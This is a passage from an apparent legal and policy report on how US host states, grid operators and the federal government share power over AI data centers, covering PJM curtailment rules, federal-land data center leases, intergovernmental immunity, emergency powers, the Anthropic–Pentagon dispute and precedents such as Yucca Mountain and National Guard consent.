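PJM matters for frontier compute because its territory includes Ohio and Virginia, two of the states with the most large AI data centers. It is also short of power. In its auctions, power plants commit to be available in a future year. The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in mid-2028, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needed, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*.

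On August 13, PJM asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service. Under it, a large data center that started drawing power after June 1, 2027 could connect without bringing new generation, but it would be among the first to lose grid power in a shortage. It could avoid these early cuts by arranging for enough new generation to cover its peak demand. PJM also planned a one-time purchase of new capacity, and data centers covered by it would also avoid the early cuts.

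The plan would have worked much like the Texas law. PJM would identify a period when supply might be too low to maintain its reserves or prevent outages from spreading. It would then calculate how many megawatts each local utility had to shed in its zone and order the cuts. The utility would make new large loads reduce their demand or switch to backup power. E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* reports that PJM would pay them for this, and that the cuts could begin before PJM called on the customers who ordinarily reduce demand just ahead of an emergency.

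PJM (2026) argued in its filing that the plan fell within FERC's authority over transmission and wholesale markets because accepting cuts was a condition of taking transmission service. It described the plan as "cooperative federalism" that left retail matters to the states. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* describes the same division, with PJM assigning reductions to zones while states and utilities decided how to spread them among individual customers. PJM also pointed to the Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, which lets some large loads take interruptible power until new supply or transmission is ready.

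Federal law forbids undue discrimination between electricity customers, so PJM had to justify treating new data centers worse than old ones. It argued that the new ones were a separate class. The cuts would apply only in years when new large loads without their own capacity had caused a shortfall, and each of those loads could avoid them by supplying more power.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that it did so on the grounds that the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. FERC objected especially to PJM telling states and local utilities which customers to cut off and how to set rates, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

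PJM's plan left the states less choice than its statements about cooperation suggested. Illinois could have chosen which of two new data centers in Chicago to cut, but it could not have cut an older factory before them, because PJM had already decided that new large loads would be cut first. That order is probably what turned an instruction to a utility about how many megawatts to cut into a decision about which retail customers to cut.

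Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that FERC kept two small pieces of the plan. One is the Large Load Registry, which PJM launched on October 12. Utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site. According to E&E News, the planned registry would cover new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and record their location and power supply. The registry should make large data centers easier to find, but it can't show who is training a model.

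FERC let the states decide whether data centers should lose power first. Commissioner David Rosner said that data centers not serving critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators had to set the rules. He added that utilities should cut off these data centers only when reliability required it, after voluntary reductions had run out. Each state in PJM can therefore set its own order in which customers lose power.

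It was unclear in October whether PJM would try again to make new data centers the first to lose power. It has since worked on related problems. FERC had suspended the separate purchase of new capacity until February 28, 2027, largely because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM planned to file a revised version by October 29 (Howland, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*, 2026). In November it also proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). A joint review could decide how soon a data center connects, but it would not settle who loses power once everyone is connected.

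The division of authority after the October ruling looks like this:

| Decision in a shortage | ERCOT's part of Texas | PJM's region |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the emergency | ERCOT, under state oversight | PJM, under federal oversight |
| Setting the total reduction | ERCOT | PJM |
| Choosing which customers lose power first | State law, ERCOT and the utilities | Each state's regulators and its utilities |
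| Special duties for large new data centers | SB 6 | Left to each state |

### Data centers with their own power plants

These rules have little effect on a data center that doesn't use the grid. If its own gas turbines supply all its electricity, ERCOT and PJM have no line to disconnect, and a grid shortage is no reason to turn it off. The state would have to rely on other powers, such as its authority over the turbines' air permit. It might also have some influence over the fuel. Texas regulates pipelines that run only within the state and can set priorities for gas during a shortage, but FERC regulates interstate pipelines.

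Data centers that combine their own generation with a grid connection are easier for a state to regulate. SB 6 lets Texas review a new large load's plan to take power directly from an existing plant that has been supplying the grid. ERCOT has up to 120 days to study the arrangement once it has the necessary information. The Public Utility Commission then has 60 days to approve it, deny it or impose conditions, such as requiring the data center to reduce its demand during certain events. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead automatically.

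This review has large gaps. It covers only plants that were registered as stand-alone generators by September 1, 2025, so a developer can build a new power plant for its data center without review. It also exempts arrangements in which the customer's parent company already owned most of the plant at the start of 2025. The legislature was mainly worried about losing power that the rest of Texas already used. FERC had a similar concern in PJM. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that an existing plant there cannot withdraw its capacity from the grid to serve a data center until the transmission upgrades needed for reliability are in service.

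Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants, and the White House has encouraged them to provide their own electricity. According to PJM's filing, 38 data center companies had joined the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge by August, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation to meet their needs and to pay its full cost. A company can keep that promise by paying for a distant plant that supplies it through the grid, so the pledge doesn't show how many sites will be able to run without the grid.

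Abbott's audit covers on-site generation, so its findings should give a better idea of how much planned capacity in Texas could keep running through a grid emergency. The findings may still understate that capacity, because developers who never intend to use the grid have no reason to ask ERCOT for a connection.

### Using the grid against a president

The power to cut electricity gives more direct control over a data center than the power to deny a construction permit, because it works on machines that are already running. A utility can cut the power without the chip owner's consent, and much faster than an attorney general can win an injunction. In a genuine shortage, the utility would not need the White House's permission either.

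However, SB 6 authorizes a shutoff only during a power shortage. If the governor of Texas wanted to stop a president from using a data center in Abilene when the grid had plenty of spare power, ERCOT would have no emergency to declare. ERCOT publishes data on the grid's condition in near real time, and power plant owners and electricity traders watch it constantly. They would notice a false alert within minutes, and the data center's lawyers would probably be in court the same day.

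A governor in Ohio or Virginia would have even less authority to switch off a data center. The October ruling lets those states choose who loses power first, but PJM decides when there is an emergency. A state could put data centers at the top of its list, but there might not be a shortage severe enough to use the list for years.

To apply Rosner's distinction between critical and other functions, state regulators would have to ask what each data center does, which would bring them closer to controlling particular uses of the chips. They could reasonably decide that a site running hospital systems should keep its power longer than one training a new model. But a data center used by the military would have a strong claim to be critical. If a state ranked it lower because it served the federal government, the ranking would conflict with intergovernmental immunity.

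Because states control the terms of retail service, a state legislature could try to broaden the grounds for disconnection by requiring large data centers to accept it during any emergency the governor declared. Such a law would be far more useful than SB 6 against a president, but a governor could abuse it far more easily. It would also invite a claim that the state was using retail electricity rules to control national policy, and it would give developers another reason to build their own power plants.

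Even after a data center was disconnected, the national executive could move a finished model to another state, or resume an interrupted training run when the power returned. ERCOT's grid is separate, so a Texas shortage would not necessarily affect data centers elsewhere. A president who could not wait might also ask the Energy Department to use its emergency powers over electricity, which extend to Texas.

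## How Washington can go around a host state

A host state has little leverage over a president who can get compute without its permits or electricity. The executive branch can lease federal land to data center developers, rely on the immunity that shields federal contractors from some state laws, or issue emergency orders to utilities and suppliers. It can also pressure an AI company directly, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic in 2026.

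### Data centers on federal land

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025 (Federal Register, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). It directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer land for large data centers and the Defense Department to lease space on military bases. The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order also revoked a Biden order that had attached climate and diversity requirements to data centers on federal land, and directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews.

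That month the U.S. Department of Energy chose four of its own sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In March 2026 it added a project at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. The planned Portsmouth data center would be 10 gigawatts, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. The Army chose companies for two bases, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

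Progress at the federal sites has been uneven. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported the search for developers at Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, but the government has not announced a developer for Idaho. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reports that by August 2026 the Energy Department had turned down the Oak Ridge proposals for now because it wanted to concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) warns that the Savannah River selection is not a final lease, and the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* gives a similar warning.

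| Site | Developer | Planned size | Planned power supply | Latest announced status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Group led by SoftBank | 10 GW | 9.2 GW of gas plants on the site, plus new transmission lines | Lease not yet signed in August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, connected to the grid | Lease not yet signed in August 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
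| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW on the site, first gas and later nuclear | Lease talks since July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | Not announced | Not announced | Proposals sought in September 2025 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Developer may build its own | Lease talks since March 2026; first operation expected in fiscal 2027 |
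| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Developer may build its own | Lease talks since March 2026; first operation expected in fiscal 2029 |

The government would own the land under these data centers but little else. At Paducah, Brookfield would lease the land and run the campus, while NextEra Energy would own the gas plants and batteries, according to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reported in July that Brookfield was still talking to possible tenants. A president would therefore be a landlord with no automatic right to use the chips. He could ask for that right in the lease, perhaps as a share of the capacity or priority in an emergency, without needing any state's consent.

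Kentucky still has some say over the $100 billion federal project at Paducah. A local cooperative, Jackson Purchase Energy, would sell the campus electricity bought wholesale from Big Rivers Electric. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) acknowledges that the Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve their power agreement. But POWER describes the commission's role as deciding rates and who pays the costs, and neither task gives it a reason to ask what the chips will compute.

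The Army sites may depend less on their host states. MeriTalk's *Army Reaches Conditional Deal for Hyperscaled Data Centers* reports that the leases will let the developers build their own power and water systems. Fort Bliss is also next to El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's grid, so Texas could not use ERCOT's curtailment rules there even if the developer bought power from the local utility.

### Which state laws apply on federal land

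State law normally applies to people and companies even on federal land, but the Constitution's Property Clause lets Congress make rules for federal property that override conflicting state law. In *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), state officials had rounded up wild burros on federal land, and the Supreme Court held that a federal act protecting the animals prevailed over state law.

Federal enclaves are an exception to a state's usual power over land within its borders. The Constitution gives Congress exclusive power over places that the United States acquires, with the consent of the state legislature, for forts, arsenals and other "needful buildings". State laws in force at the time of the transfer generally continue there as federal law. Later state laws do not apply unless the state reserved the power to pass them or Congress allows them. A moratorium that Texas enacted in 2027 would probably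 not apply in an enclave it had given up decades earlier. One base can contain parcels with different legal histories, so a developer's lawyers will want to check the status of the exact plot.

Congress has let states regulate the federal government on some subjects. The Clean Air Act makes federal facilities follow state air pollution rules much as private ones do. The president may exempt a federal agency's own source of emissions for up to a year at a time if he finds this to be in the paramount interest of the United States. It isn't obvious that this exemption could cover turbines owned by NextEra. Congress also bars federal agencies from buying electricity in ways that break state utility law, with an exception for some military needs.

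The closest precedent for a private developer on federal land is *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987). The Granite Rock company mined limestone in a national forest at Big Sur under a plan approved by the US Forest Service. California also required a state coastal permit. The company argued that no state permit could apply to its federal mining claim, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument 5–4.

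The Court separated environmental regulation, which limits the damage a project does, from land-use planning, which decides what the land is for. It assumed without deciding that federal law had displaced state land-use planning in national forests, but it let California require a permit to protect the environment. It left open whether federal law might override a particular permit condition, because Granite Rock had sued before applying and California had not yet set any conditions.

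On this reasoning, Kentucky could cap pollution from the Paducah turbines, but an order that simply kept data centers off the site would look like land-use planning. The pauses in New York and Texas are harder to classify, because the governors used environmental permits to temporarily stop a whole category of building. The longer a pause lasted, the more it would look like land-use planning.

The land-use statutes that the Court discussed govern national forests and other public lands. They would be most relevant to a project like the one described in McCandless's *Data center project highlights concerns on public land use*, a 4-million-square-foot data center proposed for Bureau of Land Management land south of Boise. Local officials oppose it. A court would have to start from different laws at Paducah, where the Energy Department relied on the Atomic Energy Act and the 1993 Hall Amendment.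 The amendment lets the department lease property it doesn't need at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring.

### Companies that run compute for the government

The federal government does not need its own land if it can rent compute in a commercial data center. A federal contract does not exempt the data center's owner from building codes or pollution limits. But intergovernmental immunity, the doctrine that invalidated Washington State's law on Hanford workers, can protect a contractor from a state law that would stop federal work. The clearest recent rulings concern immigration detention, which the federal government often contracts out to private companies.

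California passed AB 32 in 2019 to phase out private detention facilities. The ban covered private prisons generally, with some exceptions, and did not single out immigration detention. But Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) held nearly all of its California detainees in private facilities, so the ban would have forced it to change how it operated there. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 8–3 that the ban was probably unconstitutional when applied to ICE's contractors. Congress had let federal officials decide how to arrange detention, and California could not overrule them by banning the companies they hired.

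New Jersey targeted immigration detention more directly with a 2021 law that barred private companies from signing, renewing or expanding contracts to hold immigrants. CoreCivic, which ran a detention center in Elizabeth, sued. In *CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025), the Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for the company. The majority reasoned that a state may not regulate a private party in a way that severely undermines a federal function. The dissenting judge thought the law regulated only private companies, as states are normally free to do.

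AB 32 is the more worrying example for a host state because it was close to a general law. A state that closed every data center above a certain size would avoid discriminating against federal contractors, but it might still lose in court if the closures stopped federal work.

The state could reply that computing isn't much like detention, because the Defense Department can rent similar chips elsewhere. That would usually be a good argument, but it would fail if the president could not do without a particular site, which is also when a veto would matter most. Closing the site would then seriously undermine a federal function. The state might also argue that immunity protects only lawful federal functions. This could work against, say, a surveillance program that Congress had forbidden, but the state would have to find out about the program and prove to a judge that it was illegal.

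These rulings do not bind federal courts in Texas, Ohio or Virginia, which are in other circuits. Those courts could decide a similar case differently, at least until the Supreme Court rules on the issue.

Reporting duties are easier to defend than bans. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the state required companies that shipped liquor to military bases to label the bottles and file monthly reports. The rules were meant to keep cheap liquor from the bases out of the local market. The Supreme Court upheld both, even though they could make the military's liquor more expensive. A state could cite this case to defend a law requiring all large data centers to report their biggest customers, though the Defense Department would no doubt reply that its use of AI chips is more sensitive than its use of liquor.

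States also have more control over their own institutions. In *McHenry County v. Raoul* (2022), another federal appeals court upheld an Illinois law that made counties give up their immigration detention contracts. A similar law could presumably stop a public university from renting its supercomputer to a federal agency, though university supercomputers are much smaller than the largest commercial sites.

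### Emergency orders

Under two federal laws, the executive branch can order private companies to act without asking a state first. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act covers the generation, transmission and delivery of electricity. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's.

| | Section 202(c) | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act |
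|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, or an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of power or fuel, or "other causes" | The president considers the order necessary or appropriate to promote national defense |
| Time limit | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law; otherwise no fixed number of days | None for each order, but most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it |
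| Judicial review | A request for rehearing at the Energy Department, then a federal appeals court | An ordinary suit in federal district court |
| During review | The order stays in force unless the department or a court suspends it | The order stays in force unless a court suspends it |

The Trump administration has used Section 202(c) aggressively. Michigan's regulators had approved a plan to close the state's J.H. Campbell coal plant, but on May 23, 2025, about a week before it was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay open. He issued new orders as the old ones expired, which kept the plant available into 2026. Michigan's attorney general challenged the federal order in court, but the plant kept running in the meantime.

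During a winter storm in January 2026, Wright used the same power to let ERCOT, and then PJM, call on backup generators at data centers. Following such an order does not violate state or local environmental law. A host state therefore can't rely on its air permits to limit how long a data center runs on diesel in an emergency, because a federal order can override the limit for 90 days and then for another 90.

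Section 202(c) would be a less certain answer to a state that disconnected one data center while the grid had plenty of power. In *Richmond Power & Light v. FERC* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the section was aimed at temporary emergencies in which demand exceeds supply. The Energy Department could rely on the section's phrase "other causes", but it would have to persuade a court that one customer's lost supply was an electricity emergency. The data center would probably have its power back during the appeal, which could take months. California's proposed shutdown order would similarly favor the state while a developer challenged it.

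The Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, so the Defense Department could probably demand computing time from a cloud company ahead of its commercial customers. Willfully refusing a valid order is a crime, and a company that complies is not liable for the other contracts it has to break.

Presidents have used the act for both energy and AI. In January 2001, the Clinton administration relied partly on it to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a nearly bankrupt California utility. In 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted in SB 53. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

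A priority order does not replace a missing state permit or restore electricity that has been cut off. The Justice Department could argue that a valid order preempts any state decision that makes the order impossible to fill, but the state would have a reasonable counterargument if it was enforcing an ordinary pollution law. A president also cannot take over a data center just because he says there is an emergency. President Truman tried this with the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had no authority to seize them.

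### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, and no state permit was involved. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

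American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

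In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services.

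Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and told him that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

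Hegseth never carried out the Defense Production Act threat, so no court decided whether the act can force a developer to drop its usage limits. Anthropic would have had a reasonable defense, because federal rules let suppliers reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept their regular terms of sale or if the order is for a service they don't perform.

On February 27, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

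Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on March 26 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Her preliminary injunction covered one designation and the directives from Trump and Hegseth (Reddy, Talati and Andrews, 2026, *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by D.C. Circuit*). On August 27 she decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair process before acting. The Pentagon remained free to choose another AI vendor.

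The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend Anthropic's other designation and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two statutes define the risk differently. The statute in Lin's case requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the statute in the D.C. Circuit case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter.

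The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor in this position must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had intended this.

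*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases. It can keep Claude out of the Department of War's systems and its contractors' defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

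Anthropic never agreed to the two disputed uses, and the department turned to punishing the company instead. But the refusal covered only one company's model, and Hegseth had already pointed out that he could buy from others. A single host state that refused would have the same problem, because Washington could use data centers in other states.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also make it harder for a state to check the federal government by regulating developers. Suppose California required every frontier developer to train its models to refuse mass surveillance of Californians. The ruling depended on what a supplier does to its product, not on its reasons, so the Defense Department might be able to designate a developer that complied as a supply chain risk. If California's law allowed it, the developer could offer the federal government a separate version without the restriction, but the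 state would then lose its check on the customer that worried it most.

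## Two older state checks on national power: nuclear sites and the National Guard

States refused the federal government things it wanted long before AI data centers existed. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear reactors, although federal regulators were still licensing them. In 2002 Nevada rejected a federal nuclear waste site. For more than 30 years, governors could keep their National Guard troops out of some federal missions. Some of these refusals lasted much longer than others, and the reasons are relevant to what a host state could do about AI compute.

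### California stops new reactors

A reactor's used fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. Plants keep it in pools of water, which engineers designed for short-term storage because the industry expected to reprocess the fuel. That reprocessing never happened, and by the early 1980s American plants had about 8,000 metric tons of used fuel and no permanent place to put it. A plant whose pool filled up might have to close.

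California barred its energy commission from certifying any new nuclear plant until the commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste. Two utilities sued in 1978, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 preempted this moratorium. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

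The justices divided authority over nuclear power by subject. Federal regulators control radiation safety, including how companies build and run reactors. States decide whether they need more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it and what customers pay. States made those decisions before nuclear power existed, and the 1954 act did not change that authority. A moratorium based on safety would have been invalid even if it contradicted no federal rule, because Congress had taken over the whole field of nuclear safety.

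The case therefore depended on why California had acted. A committee of the state assembly had described the waste problem as "largely economic". Until the federal government chose a disposal method, nobody could estimate what disposal would cost or be sure that new plants could keep running. The utilities suspected that this economic reason was a pretext, and they had some evidence. Legislators had passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have imposed a similar ban and cited harm to California's land and people.

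The Supreme Court accepted the economic explanation without investigating it. The justices observed that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, so a search for the true motive often fails. The search would also have been pointless in this case, because California could have stopped new reactors anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds. If the state was misusing this power, Congress could take it away.

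The utilities also argued that the moratorium conflicted with federal licensing and frustrated Congress's goal of promoting nuclear power. But a federal license only permits a company to build a reactor, so a utility could obey both governments by not building. The moratorium didn't frustrate Congress's goal either, because Congress had left states enough authority to slow or stop nuclear power for economic reasons. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the result surprised many observers. All nine justices agreed on it, and two would have let a state refuse new reactors for safety reasons too.

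California's victory covered only new plants that private utilities wanted to build. The Supreme Court warned that the state could not regulate a reactor's construction or operation, whatever its reasons. The state also could not obstruct the federal government's own projects. In the 1960s a California town tried to block power lines that the Atomic Energy Commission needed for its own work. A federal appeals court sided with the town, but Congress amended the act in 1965 to overturn that decision.

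The data center pauses in Texas and New York rest on similar traditional powers over electricity, land and water. States have more freedom over AI now than California had over reactors, because no federal agency has exclusive authority over AI safety. If Congress created one, a state might have to defend a pause entirely on grounds such as electricity supply and cost, which can stop applying. California's moratorium was to end once the federal government had an approved disposal method, and a pause based on a power shortage is hard to justify once developers bring their own power plants.

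A federal plan for where to put data centers could threaten host states more than a federal policy of building more of them. In 1946 the Court ruled that a company did not need Iowa's permit to get a federal license for a hydroelectric dam, because Congress had given a federal commission the job of comprehensive planning. The justices distinguished that case in 1983, reasoning that nuclear regulators had no such job.

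### How far courts look behind a state's motive

The Supreme Court returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine uranium near Coles Hill, Virginia, but state law bans uranium mining. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the milling of uranium ore and the storage of the radioactive waste left over, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared the milling and storage, which only the NRC could regulate.

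Virginia won 6–3, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for three justices that courts should usually ask what a state did and ignore why. In his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, he worried that examining motives would lead judges to question governors and legislators under oath, that courts might uphold one state's law and strike down an identical law elsewhere, and that legislators would learn to hide their reasons. But he conceded that a court might look harder at a state law that came close to a core federal power, as California's reactor moratorium did.

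Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also writing for three, agreed that the mining ban was valid but thought Gorsuch's discussion of motive went further than the case required. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others dissented, objecting to a state using its authority over one subject to indirectly control another that it may not regulate. Hammond (2019), in *Opinion Analysis*, concluded that the ruling left the role of a state's purpose unclear.

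Roberts's objection would apply very well to a governor who blocked data centers to restrain the president. The state would be using its authority over buildings to influence national defense or federal law enforcement, which are much closer to the core of federal power than mining is. A host state could not count on all six justices who sided with Virginia.

A legislature would probably be safer than a governor, because it is difficult to prove what a hundred legislators had in mind, while a governor may have stated his reasons publicly. An agency has a further problem, because state law normally requires it to give reasons for refusing a permit and lets the applicant challenge them.

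### Nevada's veto of Yucca Mountain

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress gave states a formal veto over permanent nuclear waste repositories within their borders. Once the president recommended a site, the host state's governor or legislature had 60 days to send Congress a notice of disapproval. The notice blocked it unless both houses passed a resolution approving the site within 90 days of continuous session. A simple majority in each house was enough, and special rules prevented a Senate filibuster.

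In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study only one site, Yucca Mountain, a ridge on federal land about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. President George W. Bush recommended it on February 15, 2002. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, sent his notice of disapproval on April 8. The House voted 306 to 117 to override him in May, the Senate followed on July 9, and Bush signed the resolution on July 23, ending Nevada's veto after about 15 weeks.

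The Energy Department hoped to open the repository in 2010, but it never opened. Nevada slowed the project with lawsuits and its ordinary power over water.

In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected Nevada's constitutional challenge to the site but ruled for the state on the radiation standard. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard protected the public for 10,000 years, although Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had warned that the danger might peak much later. The agency did not finish a new standard, covering a million years, until 2008.

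In 2000, Nevada's state engineer, who allocates water, refused the department permanent water rights for the repository because he found that the project would harm the public interest. The two governments fought over water for years, and in 2007 a federal judge declined to order Nevada to let the department use state water to drill test holes.

The department finally applied for an NRC license in June 2008, and Nevada filed more than 200 objections. By then Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat who had become Senate majority leader in 2007, was cutting the project's budget. Barack Obama opposed the site in his 2008 campaign, and in 2010 his Energy Department tried to withdraw the application. The NRC's licensing board ruled that the department couldn't, but Congress stopped funding the project and the NRC suspended its review.

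In 2013, a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume work with the roughly $11 million it had left. NRC staff finished their safety review in January 2015. They found that the proposal met most requirements, but that the department still lacked the necessary land and water rights. During his first term, President Trump asked Congress for money to restart licensing, did not get it, and dropped the request in 2020.

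The loss of funding did more than anything else to stop Yucca Mountain. Nevada's lawsuits and water decisions mattered because they helped keep the project unfinished until the state's allies controlled the Senate and then the White House. Another host state could not count on one of its own senators leading the Senate at the right time.

Delay also helped Nevada, but it might not help a state that hosts AI data centers. While Nevada fought, the waste stayed at power plants in other states, as Nevada wanted. If Ohio spent ten years fighting a new federal data center, the president could still use the existing ones during that time.

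Texas was less successful against a private waste storage site that the NRC licensed in 2021. It had sent the agency comments but had not formally joined the licensing case, so the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that the state could not challenge the license in court. A state that wants to use delay as a check has to start early and follow the federal procedure.

### Governors lose their veto over Guard missions

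The National Guard is the closest thing in American law to an armed force with two commanders. Since 1933, everyone who has joined a state's Guard has also joined the National Guard of the United States, a reserve of the federal military. The governor normally commands Guard members, but when the president orders them to federal duty, they temporarily leave the state force and answer to him. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the Supreme Court compared this to keeping a civilian hat, a state militia hat and an army hat, and wearing one at a time.

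In 1952 Congress let the military order Guard units to active duty without a national emergency, but only if the governor consented. Governors apparently consented routinely for more than 30 years. In 1985 California's governor refused to send 450 Guard members to train in Honduras, and Maine's governor soon refused a similar mission. Congress responded in 1986 with the Montgomery Amendment, which bars governors from withholding consent for duty abroad over objections to its location, purpose, type or schedule.

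Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued over a training mission to Central America in January 1987, citing the clause of the Constitution that reserves to the states the authority to train the militia. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It reasoned that Guard members on federal duty are in the Army, so the Army is training them and the state's authority over its militia does not apply. The Constitution had never required the veto that Congress gave governors in 1952, so Congress was free to take most of it back.

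Governors kept a small part of the veto. Both sides agreed that a governor could still refuse a mission that would leave the state unable to deal with a local emergency. Minnesota said this power was almost worthless because only several hundred of its roughly 13,000 Guard members would be away at once.

Many states were content to lose the veto. The attorneys general of 23 states backed the federal government in Perpich's case, while five backed him. About 30 states had supported California in the reactor case. One likely reason for the difference is that the federal government provided almost all the Guard's funding and equipment. States that earn a lot from data centers might be similarly reluctant to defend a veto over them.

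The consent rule lasted 34 years, and governors almost never used it to oppose federal policy. About a year after two governors did, Congress removed most of the rule's force. Congress could do the same to a state's right to disapprove data centers.

### The 2025 deployments

The Montgomery Amendment concerned duty abroad. For duty inside the United States, another federal law lets the president call up the Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". His orders must go through the governors, but the Ninth Circuit held in June 2025 that this requirement gives them no veto.

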